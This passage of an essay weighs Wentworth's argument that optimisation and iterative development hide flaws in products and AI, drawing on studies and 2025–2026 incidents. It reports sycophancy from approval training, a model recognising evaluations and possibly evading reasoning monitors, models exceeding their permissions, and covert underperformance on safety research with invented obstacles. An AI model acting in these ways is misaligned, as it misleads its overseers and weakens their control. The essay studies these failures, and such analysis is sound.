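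Christiano had suggested that slow institutional progress was fixing the problem, and it was. Buyers in 2025 had official ratings that count infiltration and a minimum standard based on them, neither of which existed ten years earlier. But the government may now undo both, since political support for a fix can disappear much faster than the knowledge behind it.

### How common such flaws are

Even a perfect example would not show that such products are common. A commenter on *Preregistration* suggested checking how often many top-rated goods have serious side effects that buyers overlook. Nobody in the debate did this, but some research comes close.

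Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, in *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products in laboratories. Of two products in the same category, the one with the higher Amazon rating also had the higher test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Expensive products and premium brands got higher Amazon ratings than their test scores would predict.

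The study is good evidence that a 4.7-star rating is a poor guide to technical performance. It is weaker evidence for Wentworth's third premise, because users may be rating things that laboratories don't score, such as how easy a product is to set up. A magazine's testers could also find the product flaws in the study, and its readers could learn about them.

Denkenberger cited a retrospective study of appliance efficiency rules, which found that meeting them had cost about a tenth of what the Department of Energy predicted. If so, manufacturers of many appliances had been passing up cheap improvements until a regulator forced them to act. This fits Wentworth's view of the market quite well, but it counts against the claim that regulation merely moves the problem.

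Expert users can misjudge their tools too. In a 2025 trial, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

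That slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. In February 2026 METR reported newer data in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger.

The two results give Wentworth's argument mixed support. Skilled people missed a substantial flaw in something they used every day, as the argument predicts. But timing and random assignment were enough to expose the flaw, and it seems to have gone away within about a year, even though most users had never noticed it. Developers of AI tools were improving them for other reasons, and those improvements also fixed this flaw.

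### What one example can show

Some readers were surprised that anyone was arguing about air conditioners. One took the story as a fable to illustrate a point, and thought it silly to draw conclusions from a cherry-picked case. Others had treated it as evidence. One commenter had begun to revise their views on AI after reading the post, because they had not expected such a popular product to depend on buyers being deceived, but reconsidered when Christiano objected.

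A third view was that the example tests Wentworth's judgment. Wentworth claimed to have seen the same pattern in many industries. Readers could not check all of those cases, but if they checked this one and found that Wentworth had misread it, they had reason to doubt the others. Wentworth disliked this use of the example and preferred that readers follow the reasoning themselves instead of trusting the author.

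As Wentworth admitted, a cherry-picked example is weak evidence if it holds up and stronger evidence if it fails. Suppose hidden flaws affect either 10% or 1% of products, and someone searches 200 products for a good example. They will almost certainly find one if the rate is 10%, but they also have an 87% chance if it is 1%, so finding one barely helps to tell the two rates apart. Finding none would point strongly to 1%. A failed example is weaker evidence than finding none, because the person may have chosen badly from many good ones.

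After the home test, Wentworth argued that such flaws can't be very rare, or the debate would not have turned one up. By the same calculation, they could still be fairly rare. Wentworth also argued that if only people with unusual technical knowledge can see some flaws, there are probably others that nobody yet knows enough to see. That is plausible, and it matters more for AI, but the air conditioner can't be an example, because engineers understood infiltration all along.

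## Whether more time exposes the flaws that matter in AI

The AI flaws that worry Wentworth most are ones that experts would miss too. Wentworth argues in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* that these flaws could also become far worse than those of ordinary industries, because AI will eventually optimize much harder than any human industry can. The result could be a "Potemkin village world" that looks amazing but has nothing behind the facade, and perhaps no living people.

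### How optimization hides flaws

Suppose people score an AI's outputs, and each score is the output's true quality plus an error. Quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. If training selects the best-scoring of 10 outputs, the winner's quality is on average 1.1 standard deviations above that of a typical output, and people overrate it by the same amount. If training selects the best-scoring of a million, both figures rise to 3.4. The overrating, which is the Goodhart effect, has tripled, as Wentworth would expect, but the selected output is also much better.

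A harder search produces mostly facade only if it becomes easier to improve how an output looks than how good it is. In the calculation, this happens if huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, because the search then mostly finds errors. That seems plausible when people can't check the work well, as with a plan whose effects take decades, and less plausible for a program that has to run. Wentworth mostly assumes it.

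Wentworth described a more specific mechanism in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay from August 2022. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers can do this by making the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgments of its outputs, has the same effect, because it removes the faults people see and rewards whatever they systematically overlook.

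Even a weak system can go wrong like this. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hold itself in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human judge. People know about this example because the researchers noticed the problem, but Wentworth worries about the cases nobody catches. On this view, one of the most likely failures is that a company sees a problem early, trains it away without finding the cause, and is left with one that is harder to see.

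Companies create such incentives all the time, and Wentworth argues that humanity has survived them because it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities. One commenter thought there was another reason: organizations that hide too many problems lose their customers, voters or members and collapse before they can do much harm to outsiders. This protection would apply to AI only if people could replace a bad system with one that doesn't share its flaws.

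Some problems stay hidden even though nobody has trained them away. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the working plans, but never asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator wouldn't prompt anyone to ask. Leaded gasoline is a historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades at large scale to show the harm.

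### How long a hidden problem takes to find

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff speeds, objected that more time lets people find more problems, and that a problem missed for weeks may turn up after months or years. Wentworth replied with a toy model in which a group of people with fixed skills can find 80% of a system's problems but will never find the other 20%, because it won't occur to them to ask the right questions. They find half of the 80% in the first week, a quarter in the next two weeks, an eighth in the next four, and so on. After 127 weeks, or about two and a half years, they have found 79.4% of all the problems.

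Wentworth invented the numbers to show that waiting soon stops helping. But a count of problems isn't quite the right measure if one missed problem can be fatal. Suppose a system has 3 or 10 fatal problems, and each is independently as easy or hard to find as the model implies. The chance of finding all of them is then:

| Time | Share of problems found | Chance of finding all of 3 | Chance of finding all of 10 |
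|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 7 weeks | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 31 weeks | 77.5% | 47% | 8% |
| 127 weeks | 79.4% | 50% | 10% |
| No limit | 80% | 51% | 11% |

Even on Wentworth's numbers, going from seven weeks to two and a half years more than triples the chance of finding all ten problems, though the group still fails about nine times in ten. Most of that gain comes in the first seven months, and more time after that helps very little.

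Davidson similarly argued, without the arithmetic, that extra time is valuable as long as there is some chance that no fatal problem is permanently out of reach. Wentworth thought it would be "one hell of a miracle" if the number of such problems were exactly zero. Wentworth also clarified that the model implies certain doom only if people rely on trial and error, and hoped that mathematical tools could find the problems that trial and error misses.

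Another commenter, Ege Erdil, asked whether Wentworth meant that the chance of failure never falls below some floor, or that it is roughly the same however long the takeoff lasts. These claims are very different, because the chance could fall from 90% with a six-month takeoff to 40% with a ten-year one without ever going below 35%. Wentworth meant that it stays roughly constant. He expected people to notice nearly all problems within minutes or not at all. In his view, people either know to ask where the replacement air comes from or they don't, and most adults no longer learn new questions of this kind at any meaningful rate.

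Erdil didn't see why so few problems should fall between those people notice quickly and those they never notice. If someone starts with no idea how long people take to notice a problem, six months without noticing suggests that it takes a year or more, not that it takes forever. Visitors to the house might remark on the hot back room, and eventually somebody would suspect the air conditioner. The Romans didn't know how malaria spread, but they worked out that it had something to do with bad air. Erdil added that alignment researchers are very different from typical buyers, so most people's habits are weak evidence of how researchers would behave.

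Wentworth compared an unnoticed problem to a coin that comes up heads 50 times in a row. Just as the coin probably has two heads, people will probably never notice the problem. Erdil agreed that this supports a floor on the chance of failure, but didn't think it explained why the chance should settle near that floor after about a week.

Erdil has the stronger argument here, partly because Wentworth's own examples support it. People discovered the harm from leaded gasoline after decades. By Wentworth's account, poor replication in medicine went on for at least a century before researchers measured it. The Costco customer who bought a one-hose unit worked out the flaw alone, but it took much longer than minutes. A list of known examples can't show how many problems nobody has ever found. It does show that many problems take months, years or decades to find, so the length of a takeoff matters.

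Wentworth has conceded something close to this. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that the real problem with a fast takeoff is the deadline. If an irreversible catastrophe is coming, people have a limited number of attempts before it, and a slow takeoff gives them more. The commenter added that AI systems keep changing as they become more capable, so later attempts address a somewhat different problem. Wentworth replied, "You are correct."

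### What else people could do with the time

Davidson listed three more uses for a period with powerful but not yet overwhelming AI. Researchers could demonstrate alignment failures to skeptical colleagues, test proposed solutions on strong systems, and use those systems to help with the research. Wentworth answered that demonstrations and tests help only with failures that people can see. He also argued that by the time AI could speed up the hard parts of alignment research, it would be doing most AI research and already improving at a runaway pace.

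That leaves very little time in which AI is a useful assistant. Davidson replied that if AI automated half of both kinds of research, it could help with alignment before the runaway stage, though it would also bring that stage closer. A leading company could also choose to put its AI to work on alignment first. Christiano thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking (an AI getting a high score by cheating) in the laboratory beforehand and measure whether their fixes work. If AI systems learn to deceive their developers, he gives better than even odds that researchers can study this in the same way. Failures are much easier to see when someone produces them on purpose than when they appear unexpectedly in a product.

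Wentworth sharply distinguishes worlds where iteration works, in which humanity probably survives, from worlds where it fails, which he thinks deserve most of the attention. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, called this a false dichotomy. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it may bring the world partway to safety, and whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is.

Wentworth answered that ordinary business already provides this sort of iteration. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies train the faults away. He argued that extra work on RLHF by alignment researchers would change the outcome only if the normal amount fell just short, and he considered that range of difficulty negligibly small. Ngo thought there were intermediate cases where RLHF works only because people researched it in advance, or where finding failures early leads to better methods.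 He also found it odd that Wentworth relied on an argument by Christiano, who thinks the effect in question is far less important.

Nobody in this exchange had evidence about how wide the middle range is. If it is wide, a slower takeoff helps for the same reason more research does. A later response, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, discusses whether developers could start from an AI that mostly accepts correction in familiar settings and carefully iterate toward one that always does. Its author hasn't given up on the idea, but thinks trying it with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

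Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objected to Wentworth's claim that people will probably solve highly visible problems by default. He pointed out that an AI copying itself around the internet and causing blackouts would be obvious, and that he still worries about it. Pandemics are obvious too, and humanity hasn't solved them after thousands of years. Wentworth called the basic point fair. It weakens the case for focusing only on hidden flaws, but it doesn't support the view that a slow takeoff would be safe, because people also have to act on the problems they notice.

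### Whether checking is easier than producing

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of the disagreement with Christiano to a single belief. On this account, Christiano thinks it is generally easy to verify whether a solution is good. If so, people can safely hand alignment research over to AI and inspect the results. Wentworth thinks that most things in an ordinary house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have flaws that the owner hasn't noticed but would gladly pay to fix, and that alignment research by AI would have the same sort of flaws. Wentworth gave Christiano's supposed view approximately zero probability.

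Several readers said this wasn't Christiano's view. One who shares his view said the claim is that checking is *easier than producing*, which can be true even if checking is hard. An unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator counts against this claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than spotting the flaw. This commenter also said that the air conditioner had very little bearing on alignment for either side. Another commenter said that Christiano finds hiring hard because it is difficult to tell whether someone is good at a job.

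The air conditioner fits both claims. Checking was hard, because Wentworth's home test could not measure the loss reliably and the 40% that he and Christiano agreed on is only an estimate on paper. But checking was still much easier than designing and manufacturing an air conditioner.

The relative claim is about whether delegating saves work, not whether the result is safe, which depends on how many serious faults get past the check. Wentworth argued in the comments that delegation is blocked if a system has even one property that people need for their survival and can't easily verify. Whether the system is strategically deceiving its developers may be one such property.

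A commenter replied that developers can verify simpler kinds of deception. If they find some, they learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive systems, and can stop using or change it. That would work if the simple kinds reliably show up before the subtle ones and the developers are willing to stop.

AI might also help with the checking. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. A person may struggle to find them, but if a second AI points out a possible bug, the person can much more easily decide whether it is real. Wentworth had tried to answer this kind of proposal in 2022 with a story about a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another describes a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, and can't safely run the experiment.

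The person in Leike's bug example understands the answer once somebody points it out, while the lord in the powder example doesn't. Much of alignment research probably lies between these two cases. Another commenter observed that human research faces the same difficulty, because people who can't evaluate alignment proposals will also struggle to recognize a good one from a human.

### Who noticed recent failures

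Several AI failures from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this dispute. The people who reported them weren't testing Wentworth's argument, so applying their results to it is an interpretation.

The closest match to Wentworth's mechanism came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later.

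Training on approval produced a flaw that the approval figures didn't show, as Wentworth predicted. But it lasted only days, because many people could see it in their own conversations. Milder flattery that users enjoy and don't recognize would be a better test of his argument, and could last much longer.

OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, titled *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a similar cycle of noticing and fixing a flaw. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But as Transformer reported, GPT-6 Astra often recognizes when someone is evaluating it, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made its own tests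 much less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The 0% score may therefore mean that iteration fixed the flaw, or that the model behaves better in tests.

GPT-6 Astra also had a flaw that was harder to spot. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as making AI more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.

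The automated monitors mostly missed this, and the report came out in November, after the model had launched in September. A gap between 10% and 16% would be very hard to see in any one task. People needed to compare similar work under two conditions, much as buyers would have needed to try the same air conditioner with one hose and with two. The experts did catch the problem within months, which doesn't fit Wentworth's "minutes or never". But the problem appeared in safety research, which Davidson hoped AI would speed up.

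Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues give a more hopeful picture of that work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already noticed all ten failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents had a score to improve. The results are strong evidence that AI can help fix known flaws faster, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find new ones.

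When there is no such score, AI does much worse. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for humans. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The labels are expert opinions, so nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked, and a mistaken choice might not come to light for years. For now, AI seems better at producing alignment methods to a given measure than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. This gives Wentworth's argument some support, at least for the part of research that matters most for unknown flaws.

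### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

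In Wentworth's toy model, the group finds 72-74% of all problems within 60 to 90 days, or about nine-tenths of those it will ever find. A delay of several years would add only six to eight percentage points. The numbers are made up, but if findable problems do turn up this quickly, a short wait provides most of the benefit of trial and error. It provides much less if they turn up over years, as leaded gasoline suggests.

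The timing of the wait matters as well as its length. A model that does poor safety work without anyone noticing is most dangerous when it is helping to build its successor, because its mistakes can carry over to the new model. OpenAI's staff found such a problem by using the model and comparing its work. A wait of a few months would give other companies time to do the same before they relied on a new model for research.

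The toy model also assumes that the same people, with the same skills, keep looking. Outside testers and resident evaluators might ask questions that a company's own staff would not, and so find some of the 20% of flaws that the original group would never find. If Wentworth is right about hidden flaws, the testers and evaluators in Amodei's plan and better tools for looking inside the models matter more than whether the wait lasts 60 or 90 days.
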